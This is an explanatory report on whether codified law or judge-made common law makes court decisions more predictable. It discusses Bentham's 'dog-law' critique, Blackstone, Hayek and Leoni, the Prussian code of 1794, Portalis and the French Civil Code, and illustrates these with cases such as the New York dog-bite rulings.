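# Codification versus Common Law: Which Makes Law More Predictable?

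## What are a code, case law and legal predictability?

Codification means writing the law of a whole field, such as contract or crime, into a single systematic statute called a code. The main alternative is case law, which lawyers find in court decisions and the reasons judges give for them. France, Germany and most of continental Europe set out their private law (the law on dealings between private persons) in codes, as do many countries that borrowed from them. Comparative lawyers call this family of legal systems the civil law. England and the countries that took their law from England have common law systems, where much of the law is case law and earlier decisions bind later courts.

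For more than two centuries, lawyers have disputed whether codes or case law make court decisions easier to predict. Supporters of codes point out that a citizen can look up a numbered article but can hardly read several centuries of judgments. Linarelli (2017), in *Legal Certainty*, quotes the Oxford jurist Arthur Goodhart, who argued in the 1930s that the "certainty and rigidity" of the English method gave it a marked advantage over the Continental one. Linarelli thinks Goodhart knew little about how Continental lawyers worked. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "predictable" to mean at least three different things.

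### Codes, statutes and compilations

Most statutes deal with one problem, such as dog attacks, but a code is meant to cover more. *Principal Features and Methods of Codification* (Bergel, 1988) describes a true code as a coherent body of general and lasting rules for one or more fields, and contrasts it with legislation tailored to the circumstances of the moment.

Bergel also distinguishes codes from compilations, in which officials arrange existing texts without changing their content. Despite its name, the United States Code is a compilation. Congress passes separate acts, and an office of the House of Representatives arranges them by subject into numbered titles.

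A compilation saves a lawyer a search, but its provisions remain separate enactments. In a code, on Bergel's account, each article has meaning only through its links with the others, and the lawyer reasons from general principles to the particular question. For example, a lawyer handling a dispute over a sale in France reads the articles on sale together with the general articles on contracts. In 1804 the French legislature also repealed the older laws, ordinances and customs on the matters its new civil code covered, so lawyers had to start from the new text.

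Bergel finds few codes of this full kind in common-law countries, though the Uniform Commercial Code, an American statute on sales and other business dealings, comes close. Masferrer (2019), in *French Codification and "Codiphobia" in Common Law Traditions*, objects to this standard, arguing that there is no single model of a code, only particular codes with their own histories, and that the habit of judging every code by the French one has put common lawyers off an idea that is partly English. (The English reformer Jeremy Bentham coined the word "codification.") Masferrer's looser usage is more practical for comparing predictability. Under it, a code is any single text that legislators meant to state the law of a whole field, and several common-law legislatures have passed such texts.

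The main codes and drafts in the dispute run from Prussia to the United States:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1794 | Prussia's General Code (*Allgemeines Landrecht*) takes effect. |
| 1804 | France enacts its Civil Code, which becomes a model for much of Europe and Latin America. |
| 1848–1865 | Commissioners under the lawyer David Dudley Field draft codes for New York. The state enacts a code of civil procedure in 1848; the draft civil code of 1865 never becomes law there. |
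| 1900 | The German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, or BGB) takes effect, four years after its enactment. |
| 1952 | The sponsors of the Uniform Commercial Code publish its first official text, and American states begin to enact it. |

### How judges make law from cases

Most judgments make no law, because the parties agree on what the law is and dispute only what happened. A precedent comes from a case in which they disagreed about the law itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, the judgment in such a case typically contains the facts, the disputed legal question, the court's reasoning, its ruling, and the result for the parties. Under *stare decisis*, the common-law doctrine that a single relevant precedent can bind later courts, only the ruling, or *ratio decidendi*, is binding. Burrows (2024), in *Precedent and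 Overruling in the UK Supreme Court*, describes it as the rule or principle that explains the result. The judges' other statements about the law are *obiter dicta*, which later courts may find persuasive but need not follow.

A lower court has to respect a higher court's ruling even if its judges think the ruling wrong. The only way they can avoid applying it is to distinguish the earlier case, which means declining to apply the precedent because the facts differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trustee, someone who holds property for another person's benefit, who wrongly gives the property to a recipient who pays nothing and knows nothing of the wrong. A court rules that the recipient must return it. In a later case the recipient has also paid nothing, but has meanwhile relied on the gift, for instance by pledging the property as security for a loan. The second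 court may distinguish the first case and rule that a recipient who has relied on the gift to their own disadvantage may keep it. Even a court with no power to reject a precedent can therefore narrow it, provided that the new ruling keeps every condition of the old one, adds to them, and still supports the result that the first court reached.

Case law is harder to predict because a ruling has no official wording. In a famous British case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the judges ruled that a manufacturer could be liable to someone with whom it had no contract. The ruling might have covered only drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure if its maker is careless. Readers have to work out which from the whole judgment, and sometimes they can't. An article of a code has fixed words. The difference is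 easy to exaggerate, because courts must interpret statutes too, but they have elaborate conventions for doing so and nothing comparable for precedents.

Overruling goes further than distinguishing. The court declares the earlier decision wrong, so that it is no longer binding, and only courts of sufficient rank may do this. For most of the twentieth century the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, did not allow itself to overrule its own decisions. Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court has explained that its judges accepted some individual hardship because they feared for confidence in settled law. That changed when Gardiner (1966), the Lord Chancellor, announced that the House would depart from an earlier decision "when it appears right to do so". It would keep in mind the danger of retrospectively upsetting the basis on which people had made contracts, settled property and arranged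 their taxes.

The judges have used the power sparingly. Burrows counts 14 cases in which the House of Lords invoked it explicitly between 1966 and 2009, and three in its successor, the Supreme Court, by March 2024. In several other cases, the judges overruled a decision without mentioning the 1966 statement.

When judges overrule a precedent, they normally apply the new law to events that took place before they announced it. One of the cases in Burrows's count concerned a six-year-old boy who strayed onto an electric railway line where the fence had been broken for months. Under a 1929 House of Lords decision, occupiers of land owed trespassers no duty of care. In 1972 the House overruled that decision and found the railway board in breach of its duty to the boy, although the board had neglected the fence while the 1929 decision still stood.

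### Three senses of predictability

English lawyers traditionally speak of "certainty". Linarelli prefers "predictability" because it leaves room for probabilities. A lawyer may be able to tell a client that the odds are good but not promise an outcome. In 1960, the American jurist Karl Llewellyn similarly described a scale from pure chance, through the skilled guess, to outcomes safe enough for ordinary life.

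Legal predictability has three senses. Advance notice means that a person can tell before acting how a court will judge the act. Consistency means that different judges decide like cases alike. Stability means that the law stays the same over time. Judges sometimes distinguish these senses. *Certainty and Flexibility in the Law* (Sales, 2025) credits the shared training of English lawyers and the hierarchy of courts with promoting "predictability, consistency and stability", a list that would be redundant if the words meant the same thing.

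A specialist may be able to forecast a judgment that the client could never have foreseen, so it also matters who receives advance notice. Carr (2026), in *The ever-developing common law*, repeats the judge Tom Bingham's well-known demand that law be accessible and, so far as possible, intelligible, clear and predictable, so that people can order their affairs. Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge whom Sales quotes, concedes that the common law's flexibility makes it less certain and less accessible to people who are not professional lawyers.

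Dog bite cases in New York show that law can be predictable in one sense but not in another. In 2006 the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided *Bard v Jahnke*, a case about a bull that had injured a carpenter. It ruled that the owner of a domestic animal is liable for the harm it does only if the owner knew, or should have known, that the animal was dangerous. Carelessness alone was not enough. The owner of a dog that had never shown signs of being dangerous could therefore tell in advance that they would not be liable if it bit someone.

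Stability was poorer. In 2013 the court made an exception for farm animals that stray, in 2015 it refused to extend the exception to dogs, and in 2020 it let an injured person sue a veterinary clinic for negligence. Some lower courts looked for ways around the 2006 ruling, while others applied it under protest. One appeal court, for example, felt "constrained" to reject the negligence claim of someone hit by a metal bicycle rack that a dog had dragged into a busy street.

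In December 2018, between the second and third of those decisions, a dog bit Rebecca Flanders, a postal carrier, while she was delivering a package. The lower courts threw out her negligence claim because of the 2006 ruling. In *Flanders v Goodfellow*, a unanimous Court of Appeals overruled that decision and reinstated her claim. Halligan (2025) wrote for the court that the exceptions had made the availability of such claims "increasingly unpredictable". The court left the lower courts to decide whether the owners had been careless. The owners could have received correct legal advice on the morning of the bite and still been wrong about the law that would apply to them.

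The same case also shows a limit on consistency unrelated to the overruling, because judges applied an undisputed test to the same facts and reached different results. Flanders had a second claim, under the old test of what the owners should have known. Two other postal workers swore that the dog used to snarl and slam itself against the windows when they came to the house. The trial court and the first appeal court thought this evidence too weak to justify a trial, but the Court of Appeals thought it sufficient.

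Other rules would be unpredictable in other ways. A statute that made owners pay for every bite would give clear notice and leave judges little to disagree about, but it would be unstable if the legislature rewrote it each year. If all the judges in a state shared an unpublished view that lunging at a window proves a dog is dangerous, their decisions would be consistent, but owners would have no notice. A duty to take reasonable care can stay unchanged for a century while juries differ over whether leaving a door ajar breaches it.

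Lawyers call the two kinds of norm in these examples rules and standards. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before people act, while a court settles the content of a standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", when it judges the case. Economists analyze the choice between them largely as a question of when to spend the time and money needed to work out what the law requires. Codes and case law can each contain both. Sales observes that judge-made law tends to be open-textured while Parliament can draw hard lines, but Parliament also enacts standards such as reasonableness, and in New York judges laid down the bright-line rule of 2006 and later replaced it with a standard.

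### Where the contrast blurs

Common-law countries have many statutes, and a statute and case law often govern different parts of the same narrow question. New York's statute on dangerous dogs deals with the victim's medical costs, while claims for other losses depended on the judge-made law that *Bard* had restricted. According to LawFuel's *New York's Dual-Path Dog Bite Liability*, the statute contains a preservation clause, which left judges free to change the case law while the statute stayed the same. A dog owner who wanted to know their legal position had to consult both the statute and the case law.

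Civil-law courts also follow earlier decisions. Officially, French judges apply the law and do not make it. The French law of civil wrongs rests on five short articles of the 1804 code, and a judgment that cites none of them as its basis is legally defective. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a vast body of cases has grown up around these articles. Lawyers constantly cite those cases to the courts, although the judgments do not mention them. Under the civil-law doctrine of *jurisprudence constante*, a settled line of decisions carries great weight but is not strictly binding.

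One of the five articles covers the case of the dog. The owner of an animal, or the person using it, is responsible for the damage it causes, whether the animal was in their keeping or had strayed or escaped. That text has hardly changed since 1804 and has been much more stable than New York's law since 2006. But the drafters did not specify whether owners could escape liability by proving that they had taken every care. French courts ruled in the late nineteenth century that they could not, a rule that a reader would not find in the code itself.

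## Why did Bentham say that judge-made law could not be known in advance?

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) complained that people in England often had no legal text to start from, whereas a French dog owner could at least start from an article of the code. He made the complaint most sharply in *Truth versus Ashhurst*, a pamphlet he wrote in 1792 and published in 1823. Sir William Ashhurst, a judge of the Court of King's Bench, had told a grand jury that the English had to obey only such laws as every man had the means of knowing. Bentham replied that scarcely anyone could know a twentieth part of the laws they had to obey. He said that the shape and bulk of the statutes kept people from knowing them, and that the common law was unknowable "by its very essence".

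Bentham wrote that judges made the common law "just as a man makes laws for his dog". The owner waits until the dog does something he dislikes and then beats it. Judges, he argued, likewise told nobody beforehand what to avoid. They waited until someone had acted, said he should not have done it, and hanged him.

### The complaints behind "dog-law"

Bentham had several distinct complaints, one of which was that judge-made law is retroactive. When no earlier case covers an act, the court first states the rule in its judgment, then applies it to a person who has already acted. No lawyer could have told that person beforehand what the rule was.

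Bentham also complained that people could learn the existing rules only by watching whom the courts hanged, jailed or fined. The judges did not publish their decisions, and he said anyone else who did risked jail for contempt of court. This was an exaggeration, since private reporters openly sold volumes of King's Bench decisions. But few people outside the legal profession could have made much use of them, and Bentham reckoned that ninety-nine people in a hundred were too poor to go to court.

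Even a reader who had every volume would have had to infer the rule from the result. *Adjudication and Expectations* (Ferraro, 2013) quotes a remark from another of Bentham's works that a blow given to one dog "is no lesson to the dog who is in the next yard". Onlookers learn little from a punishment unless they know which feature of the act brought it on. The case of the snail in the ginger beer poses the same problem. Bentham concluded that only the individual decisions were real, and that the common law, considered as a system of general rules, was imaginary.

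Finally, Bentham accused lawyers of profiting from the law's obscurity. He called judges and practitioners "Judge & Co.", as if they were partners in a firm, and in his day both took fees from litigants. He also attacked legal fictions, the false statements that courts agreed to treat as true. In disputes over land ownership, for instance, lawyers pleaded that an imaginary tenant had been thrown off the land. According to *Towards a Linguistic Criticism of Legal Hegemony* (2019), Bentham thought that such fictions made ordinary people less able to reason about the law and so kept them subject to lawyers. This accusation is weaker than the others as an argument about predictability, because lawyers who profit from obscure law may still predict it accurately for paying clients. It may, however, explain why nobody in the profession hurried to fix the law.

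Bentham was defending the principle that people should know what the law requires before they have to obey it. His argument applies even if judges always agree with one another. A dog whose owner always beats it for the same things still has to be beaten before it can learn what they are.

### Why following precedent did not solve the problem

Once a court has decided a point, later litigants have some notice of the law, if the next court follows the decision. But the decision may be bad. Bentham judged laws by utility, meaning their effect on the happiness of everyone concerned. *Postema and the Common Law Tradition* (Lobban, 2022) explains that Bentham separated two kinds of utility. The original utility of a decision is the good it does apart from what anyone expected. Expectation utility arises because people plan around the existing rule and suffer when a court disrupts those plans.

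The two kinds of utility put a common-law judge in a dilemma. A judge who follows a bad precedent does harm in this case and in every later one, but departing from it defeats the expectations of people who relied on it and warns everyone else that no precedent is safe. The House of Lords faced this dilemma in the 1972 case of the boy on the railway line and departed from the precedent.

The young Bentham leaned towards following precedent. He described justice as an inflexible line, "something that will break rather than bend". But he allowed a judge to depart from a rule when the public could plainly see the benefit, because such a departure upsets few expectations. This exception does not cover the many bad rules whose defects only a specialist can see.

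A legislature is better suited than judges to change rules, because it can announce a change before it takes effect. Bentham came to think that only a legislature should change the law.

### The complete code

Bentham called his remedy the Pannomion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* defines as a complete body of law based on the principle of utility. He never finished it and Parliament never enacted it, but he described in detail how people would learn what it contained.

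In an early plan, which the historian David Lieberman reconstructed from manuscripts, Bentham proposed a digest of the law. Oldham (1991), in *From Blackstone to Bentham*, summarizes the steps. Draftsmen would condense the existing statutes, write the whole of the common law into the same text, and have Parliament endorse the result. They would then divide it into smaller codes, one for each class of people with distinct legal concerns, and print these as charts. Travelers would find the law on travel at every turnpike house, and traders would have the law of contract on the walls of their shops. Oldham thinks the scheme hopelessly impractical.

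The principle behind the charts is more sensible than the charts themselves. *Direct and indirect utilitarianism in Bentham's theory of adjudication* (Ferraro, 2010) shows that Bentham did not expect citizens to know the entire code. He wanted it written in everyday words and arranged by type of harm, so that people could find the part that concerned them without a lawyer. If they could, the code's total length did not matter to them. He still wanted as few laws as necessary, because each new one made the rest harder to understand.

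Bentham also wanted the legislature to print its reasons beside the rules. In *Of Promulgation of the Laws*, he treated publishing the reasons as almost as important as publishing the laws. Someone who knows why a rule exists has a better chance of guessing how it applies to a case that the wording leaves open.

Under Bentham's *Constitutional Code*, judges would have no power to make law, but they could propose amendments. Bentham's standard example was an old puzzle from Bologna, where a law punished with death anyone who shed blood in the street, and a medical man had operated on a patient there to cure him. The judge in such a case would suspend execution of the law, draft an amendment and send it to the legislature to accept or reject, rather than stretch the law's words to save the defendant. Ferraro notes that this was a duty, and a judge who applied a law despite thinking it would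 do harm in the case at hand was liable to punishment.

If the legislature accepts the amendment, the court applies the amended law to the case that prompted it, so the new rule is as retroactive as the judge-made law Bentham attacked in *Truth versus Ashhurst*. Lobban points out that Bentham saw this and accepted it as the lesser evil, because he thought the public would be more shocked to see the man executed than to see the law corrected. This reasoning is persuasive in the Bologna case, where the change spares a defendant. It would be harder to defend in a dispute between two private parties, one of whom had relied on the words of the code. Bentham's defence was that he expected such amendments to be rare, arising when a word or clause had slipped into a law by oversight.

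### How free were Bentham's judges?

How much notice the Pannomion could have given depends on how closely judges had to follow it, and scholars have disagreed about that since 1986. That year, the philosopher Gerald Postema argued in *Bentham and the Common Law Tradition* that Bentham wanted citizens to treat the code as a set of rules but judges to treat it as a guide. Judges would use the code to identify which expectations were at stake, then give whichever judgment produced the most utility. Postema himself saw that people would stop relying on the code once they noticed judges departing from it.

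John Dinwiddy replied in *Adjudication under Bentham's Pannomion* (1989) that Postema had confused two bodies of law. Bentham did want judges to be free of fixed rules in procedure, including the rules of evidence. In one of his examples, a man has dumped a barrow-load of rubbish beside a road, for which the penalty is five shillings, and the only witness has since left for the East Indies. A sensible judge would let the man off rather than force the witness to sail home. But on substantive law, which defines what people may and may not do, Bentham's judges had to swear never to put their own will in place of the legislature's.

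The texts support Dinwiddy on this point. Ferraro quotes a manuscript in which Bentham asks whether a judge should follow the will of the sovereign or the welfare of the people. Bentham answers that a judge who consults only his own view of the people's welfare is practicing "not judicature, but sovereignty". The distinction also makes sense because a man needs to know that dumping is an offense before he empties his barrow, but has much less need to know in advance which witnesses a court would send for.

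However, Bentham did not expect the judges Dinwiddy describes to apply the law mechanically. Ferraro's later article stresses that he thought this impossible, because a legislature can only write about classes of acts and people, and somebody has to decide whether a particular act belongs to a class. In an earlier work, Bentham had even let judges go beyond a law's wording and follow what the legislature must have meant. They had to say openly that they were doing so and send the legislature a draft of the general provision they thought the case required. If the legislature did not reject the draft within a set time, it became law. This is close to letting judges legislate, although the result would be a published text.

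According to Lobban, Postema conceded in a 2019 afterword that there was no compelling evidence that Bentham meant "no inflexible rules" to apply to all areas of law. He now held that judges and citizens would approach the code in the same way, weighing its rules against the published reasons. He also raised a new objection, that sending hard cases to the legislature exposes the litigants to political pressure. Lobban replies that Bentham made his legislature subject to elections and public scrutiny. Those safeguards might well prevent abuse, but they would not help litigants predict how the legislature would vote on their cases.

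### Blackstone: judges declare the law

The standard defense against the charge of retroactivity came from William Blackstone, whose Oxford lectures Bentham had heard as a student. In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–1769), Blackstone held that judges declare law already in force rather than make it, and that their decisions are evidence of that law. Oldham reports Blackstone's view that judges must follow precedents unless these are flatly absurd or unjust. When a court rejects a precedent on that ground, it declares that the earlier ruling never was the law. On this theory, judges never change the rules after the event.

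*Rylands v Fletcher*, a case from the 1860s, is a good test of whether judge-made law can be known in advance. Rylands had hired contractors to build a reservoir for his mill, and the water burst through old shafts and flooded Fletcher's coal mine. Mr Justice Blackburn held Rylands liable even though Rylands had not been careless. He ruled that people who bring onto their land something likely to do damage if it escapes keep it there at their own risk. An essay on the philosopher Roger Scruton's website, *the fundamental principle of common law*, considers whether Blackburn invented this rule. If so, he had penalized Rylands under a law that Rylands could not have known beforehand. But Blackburn introduced the rule with the words "We think that the true rule of law is", so he believed he was discovering it.

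Older decisions about straying cattle and leaking filth gave him some grounds for this belief. But the three judges who heard the case before him had split two to one in Rylands's favor. If trained judges could not agree on what the law already was, a mill owner could not have known it when he ordered his reservoir, even if the rule had existed all along, because nobody had yet stated it.

Blackstone's theory does more for stability and consistency. Judges who believe they are bound by existing law will look for answers in the same decisions and principles, so lawyers who know that material can often guess how they will rule. This helps lawyers first, which was one of Bentham's complaints.

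English judges eventually sided with Bentham on the creation of new criminal offenses. In 2003 the Court of Appeal heard the case of Harry Goldstein, who had posted salt to a friend as a joke. The salt leaked in a sorting office, where staff feared it was anthrax, and prosecutors charged him with public nuisance, a crime that judges had developed over centuries. According to the LCCSA's *R v R : R v Harry Chaim Goldstein* (2003), a note from an association of London criminal lawyers, the court found the crime clear enough for a person to foresee the consequences of an act, "with legal advice if necessary". Two years later the House of Lords kept the crime but quashed Goldstein's conviction. Lord Bingham quoted Bentham's passage about the dog and said that judges no longer had the power to create new crimes. Parliament has since replaced the old crime with a statutory offense, as Lord Leggatt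 noted in the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v McCafferty and others (Appellants)* (2026).

### Hayek: people already know what is fair

The economist Friedrich Hayek offered a different reply in the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973). He also defended advance notice, but thought people could have it without reading the law. He argued that they form their expectations mostly from the practices around them and a shared sense of what is just. A judge who must respect those shared ideas may therefore be easier to predict than one who can consider only the written law.

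Hayek is surely right about simple cases. Hardly anyone needs a statute to know that the owner of a ewe also owns its lamb, an example Lobban takes from the philosopher David Hume. Lobban also describes an eighteenth-century view of judging that fits Hayek's account well. People had few fixed rules to rely on in disputes over contracts and personal property. The judge acted much like an arbitrator, and the expectations at issue came from the parties' own dealings.

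But judges' ideas of what is proper can drift away from everyone else's. Seventeenth-century judges interpreted deeds by rules of construction the courts had worked out, and they refused to hear oral evidence of what a deed meant. A landowner who knew local custom well could therefore be wrong about a deed's legal meaning. Shared ideas of justice also don't settle a case like *Rylands*, where one of two people who have done nothing careless has to bear a large loss.

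Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that the cases in the law reports are a misleading sample, and that the certainty of law should be judged by the disputes that never reach court because the outcome is obvious. This is a fair objection to Bentham, whose account of judge-made law considers only cases that went to judgment. But it does not favor the common law over a code, because obvious cases also stay out of court in countries with codes, such as France.

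Hayek largely agreed with Bentham about the judge's dilemma. He accepted that case law can develop in a bad direction and that a judge who abruptly reverses a settled rule disappoints reasonable expectations. He thought the legislature should correct the law in such cases. They differed over how often this would be necessary.

### Leoni: a clear text may not last

In *Freedom and the Law* (1961), the Italian lawyer Bruno Leoni distinguished two meanings of legal certainty. The first is a precisely worded text, from which readers can learn exactly what the law is today. The second, which this report calls stability, is confidence that today's law will still apply when a long-term plan is completed. A legislature can supply the first and destroy the second, because it can replace the text at any time. Leoni defended stability against the narrow idea that a precise text gives enough advance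 notice. He thought that Roman private law and the English common law had offered stability, since judges and jurists could change them only slowly and case by case.

Bentham has no complete answer to this. Oldham cites figures showing that Parliament passed far more public statutes under George III (1760–1820) than it had a century earlier, with little coordination among them. Bentham hoped that a well-made code would need few amendments, but that depends on legislators leaving the code alone. Oldham quotes the American judge Richard Posner's remark that Bentham worried about every monopoly except the most dangerous one, the monopoly of political power.

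How fast the law changes depends less on its form than Leoni's contrast implies. The French code on harm done by animals has been far more stable than New York's case law on the same subject. Leoni himself warned that judge-made law can take on the faults of legislation when a supreme court uses its last word to overturn settled rules.

When a legislature changes a rule, people who have already acted are normally judged by the old text. The dog owners in *Flanders v Goodfellow* did not have that protection when the court changed the rule.

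## Can a code settle every case in advance?

Bentham expected that a well-made code would rarely leave judges in doubt, and he wanted them to send any doubtful cases to the legislature. Two countries tried something similar during his lifetime. Prussia enacted a very detailed code and made judges refer doubtful points to a royal commission, but dropped this requirement within four years. France had its judges refer questions to the legislature in the 1790s, then enacted a code much shorter than Prussia's, whose main author thought it impossible to foresee every case.

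### The Prussian code of 1794

The Prussian procedure grew out of Frederick the Great's distrust of his judges. In 1779 the courts ruled against a miller named Arnold in a dispute with his landlord, and Frederick concluded, possibly wrongly, that the judges had taken bribes. Lücke's *The European Natural Law Codes* recounts that he reversed the judgment, sacked his minister of justice and imprisoned the judges he blamed. The next year he forbade judges to interpret, extend or restrict the laws, and ordered a state commission to resolve any ambiguity.

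The new minister's staff, led by the jurist Carl Gottlieb Svarez, then drafted a code for the whole kingdom. They wrote it in German, without the Latin terms lawyers still used, so that ordinary Prussians could read it. Hellwege (2012), in *Allgemeines Landrecht für die Preußischen Staaten (ALR)*, puts its length at 19,194 sections. The drafters spent 68 consecutive sections on the accessories that belong to a thing, such as the livestock of a farm, trying to solve every possible case and leave no room for interpretation.

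Extracts in German History in Documents and Images' *The General Law Code for the Prussian States* show how detailed the code was. It banned preparing food in copper vessels without a tin coating. A coppersmith who sold insufficiently tinned wares lost his stock and paid a fine of ten to twenty taler, and for a repeat offense he lost his rights as a master. A coppersmith could learn almost everything he needed to know from these sections, except how thick the coating had to be.

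The French Civil Code had 2,281 articles, about an eighth as many as the Prussian code, but it covered only private law. Svarez and his colleagues also put constitutional, criminal and feudal law into the Prussian code, so comparing the number of articles is unfair. Hellwege also points out that many Prussian sections are quite abstract. One of them bases the general rights of man on the freedom to seek one's own good without infringing the rights of others.

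The drafters allowed for cases they had not foreseen, and the code's introduction gave judges separate instructions for unclear sections and for gaps in the law. A judge who was unsure what a section meant had to put the question to the commission, without naming the parties, and base his judgment on its answer. The parties could still appeal. A judge who found no law on the point had to decide the case himself from the code's general principles and its provisions on similar cases, then report the gap to the head of the judiciary. Judges were to give earlier judgments no weight as precedents.

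A judge therefore had to stop and ask the commission about one unclear word, but could proceed when no law covered the case. King Frederick William III remarked on this when he abolished references during lawsuits in March 1798. He did not see why judges who had to decide cases without any law could not also interpret an unclear one. He added that the commission was as liable to error as the courts, and that nobody could correct its mistakes, however obvious or harmful.

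From then on, Prussian judges interpreted the code themselves. The code had repealed Roman law, which had previously applied wherever local law was silent, but Hellwege reports that courts and legal writers continued to interpret the code in light of Roman law. The universities at first ignored the code. As late as 1887, the jurist Levin Goldschmidt observed that students usually left Prussian law schools knowing nothing of the law in force. So a citizen might read the German text correctly and still not foresee how a judge trained in Roman law would interpret it.

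### Why Portalis left gaps

Some French revolutionaries wanted a code far shorter than the one France eventually got. *The Code Civil Between Enlightenment and Restoration* (van Roermund, 2014) describes how the radical Jacobins rejected a first draft as too complicated. They wanted general revolutionary principles in language every citizen would understand. The drafting committee cut the text to 297 paragraphs, but by then the Jacobin leaders had fallen, and the remaining legislators found the new draft too schematic.

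In August 1800 Napoleon appointed four lawyers to try again to draft a civil code, two from the south, where Roman law applied, and two from the north, where local customs did. They had a draft by the following January. *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code*, by Portalis, Tronchet and colleagues, explains the thinking behind it. All four signed the address, but the Department of Justice Canada, which published an English translation in 2004, credits it to Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis alone. Although he championed a national code, Portalis had argued before the Revolution that uniform laws helped to bring about despotism, according to Levasseur (1969) in *Code Napoleon or Code Portalis?*.

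Portalis disagreed with the popular opinion that a few precise texts on each subject would be enough if the drafters simplified and foresaw everything. He thought that a large trading country, with many occupations and kinds of property, needed a good number of rules, and that too simple a code would leave citizens without guarantees for their most important interests. He also wrote that "foreseeing all is a goal impossible to attain."

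His first reason was that people's needs and dealings are too varied for any legislator to list. Even on subjects the legislator does consider, he will miss some details, and others are too contentious or changeable to fix in a statute. A law also stays as written while people keep doing new things, so as soon as a code is finished, "thousands of unexpected questions" come before the judge. More diligent drafters might have overlooked fewer details in 1804, but they could hardly have foreseen the need for rules on motor cars.

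Portalis therefore thought that legislation should state general maxims and principles "rich in consequences" and leave judges and legal scholars to work out the particulars. Where the code was silent, they could treat a long-established custom, an "unbroken succession of similar rulings" or an accepted maxim as law. If a case was entirely new, a judge would fall back on natural law, by which Portalis meant principles of justice that reason could discover without a statute.

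Much of the predictability in this scheme comes from outside the code. Portalis thought it fortunate that France had a continuous tradition of customs, maxims and rules, because it meant judges had to "judge today as one judged yesterday". He also relied on the judges' learning and their habit of consulting one another.

He then answered the complaint that ordinary people could not find their way through all this material. Even the simplest code would be beyond some of them, he replied, and no body of law could both anticipate every case and be understood by the humblest citizen, so people would need lawyers to advise them. Bentham wanted to end this dependence on lawyers. His plan to give each trade its own extract would have made a long code easier to use but would not have helped anyone whose case the drafters had missed.

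Portalis also addressed the objection that every citizen has a right to be judged only under a law that already existed, which is much like Bentham's complaint about dog-law. He accepted this for crimes. If no statute forbids what someone did, the court has nothing to judge, and "the lawmaker must not strike without warning". But in a private dispute, two citizens might, for example, claim the same field. If the court declines to rule because no law covers the case, their quarrel continues and may turn violent. The judge therefore has to decide, even when no rule existed beforehand.

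This is a good reason to require a decision, but it means that parties to new kinds of civil cases cannot know the rule in advance. The loser learns it from the judgment, as Rylands did in England after his reservoir flooded a mine.

Van Roermund objects instead that the work of judges and scholars, which Portalis presented as a supplement to legislation, ends up replacing it, because the scholars interpret every statute as an expression of a higher law of nature. If so, the law becomes less predictable wherever two judges disagree about what nature requires. Portalis could answer that a higher court can overturn a judge's mistaken ruling, but that helps only after the parties have gone to court.

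Portalis ended this argument by relying on experience to "fill the voids we leave". He wrote that the codes of peoples are made over time, but "strictly speaking, we do not ...".

### From referral to Articles 4 and 5

Portalis could draw on France's recent experience with judges asking the legislature for help. Before the Revolution, the French high courts, or *parlements*, had issued general rulings that bound everyone in their districts. The revolutionaries wanted only an elected assembly to make law, so in 1790 they forbade courts to issue such rulings and told them to turn to the legislature whenever they thought a law needed interpreting or a new one was needed. Lawyers call this the *référé législatif*. Referral was compulsory when lower courts kept defying the national court of cassation, which could quash judgments that broke the law.

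Portalis complained that by 1801 courts were sending litigants to the legislature whenever they found the law missing or obscure. He objected to the delay and feared that private interests would pressure the legislators. He also thought that a legislature ruling on a dispute was more dangerous than a judge, because a higher court could overturn the judge but nobody could hold the legislature to account. The Prussian rule against naming the parties would have partly addressed his worry about private influence.

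It would not have answered his objection that the legislature explains the law too late, after the parties have acted. Both codes' drafters accepted in principle that new laws should not apply to past events, but they made an exception for explanations of old laws. The Prussian exception covered all cases the courts had yet to decide. In Department of Justice Canada's translation of a later part of the address, Portalis likewise limits the principle to new laws, but protects matters already closed by a settlement or final judgment. A litigant could therefore lose because of an official explanation that did not exist when he acted.

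Under Article 4 of the finished code, a judge who refuses to decide a case on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. Article 5 forbids judges to decide cases by laying down general rules. The compulsory reference survived in altered forms until 1837, when a statute provided that if the Court of Cassation quashed a second decision in a case on the same point, the next court had to follow its view of the law in that case.

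The five short articles on civil liability, numbered 1382 to 1386 until a reform in 2016, show how much these two provisions required of judges. Anyone whose fault causes damage to another, whether deliberately or through carelessness, must repair it. People are also responsible for damage done by things in their keeping and by persons they answer for, as parents do for their young children and employers for their servants. The last two articles cover damage caused by animals and by buildings that collapse through poor upkeep or faulty construction.

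Suppose a cart breaks loose on a hill and wrecks a market stall, although the cart's keeper took every care. Article 1382 suggests that the keeper is not liable, because he was not at fault. The words in Article 1384 about things in one's keeping could make him liable, or could merely introduce the rules on animals and buildings. Article 4 requires the judge to decide the case even if the code is unclear. But under Article 5 his ruling settles only that case, so a court in the next town may read the same words differently.

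Portalis reconciled the two duties by distinguishing between interpreting a law to decide a case, which every judge must do, and settling doubts by a general pronouncement, which no judge may do. The distinction is clear in form, but a judge's reason for deciding the cart case also applies to the next cart, and if other courts accept it, it becomes a rule that no court has officially laid down. People then have to infer the rule from a series of judgments, which was one of Bentham's complaints about the common law. They could get it badly wrong on this very point, since Rabel (1950), in *Private Laws of Western Civilization*, considers that the French courts' eventual use of Article 1384 for motor cars directly contradicted Article 1382.

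The Prussian duty to report gaps was a partial remedy, because the legislature could then publish a text for future cases. Portalis wanted the French legislator to watch the courts, but the code did not require judges to report gaps.

### Did more detail make the law more predictable?

Detail gave better advance notice on the questions the drafters had foreseen. The Prussian coppersmith knew the range of his fine, whereas someone who read only Article 1382 knew that he must pay for damage caused by his fault, but not what counted as fault or damage. Detail did not remove the need for interpretation, though, because each added section contains words whose meaning may be unclear and may fit badly with the sections around it. The Prussian government had set up a commission to deal with such doubts before the code was finished.

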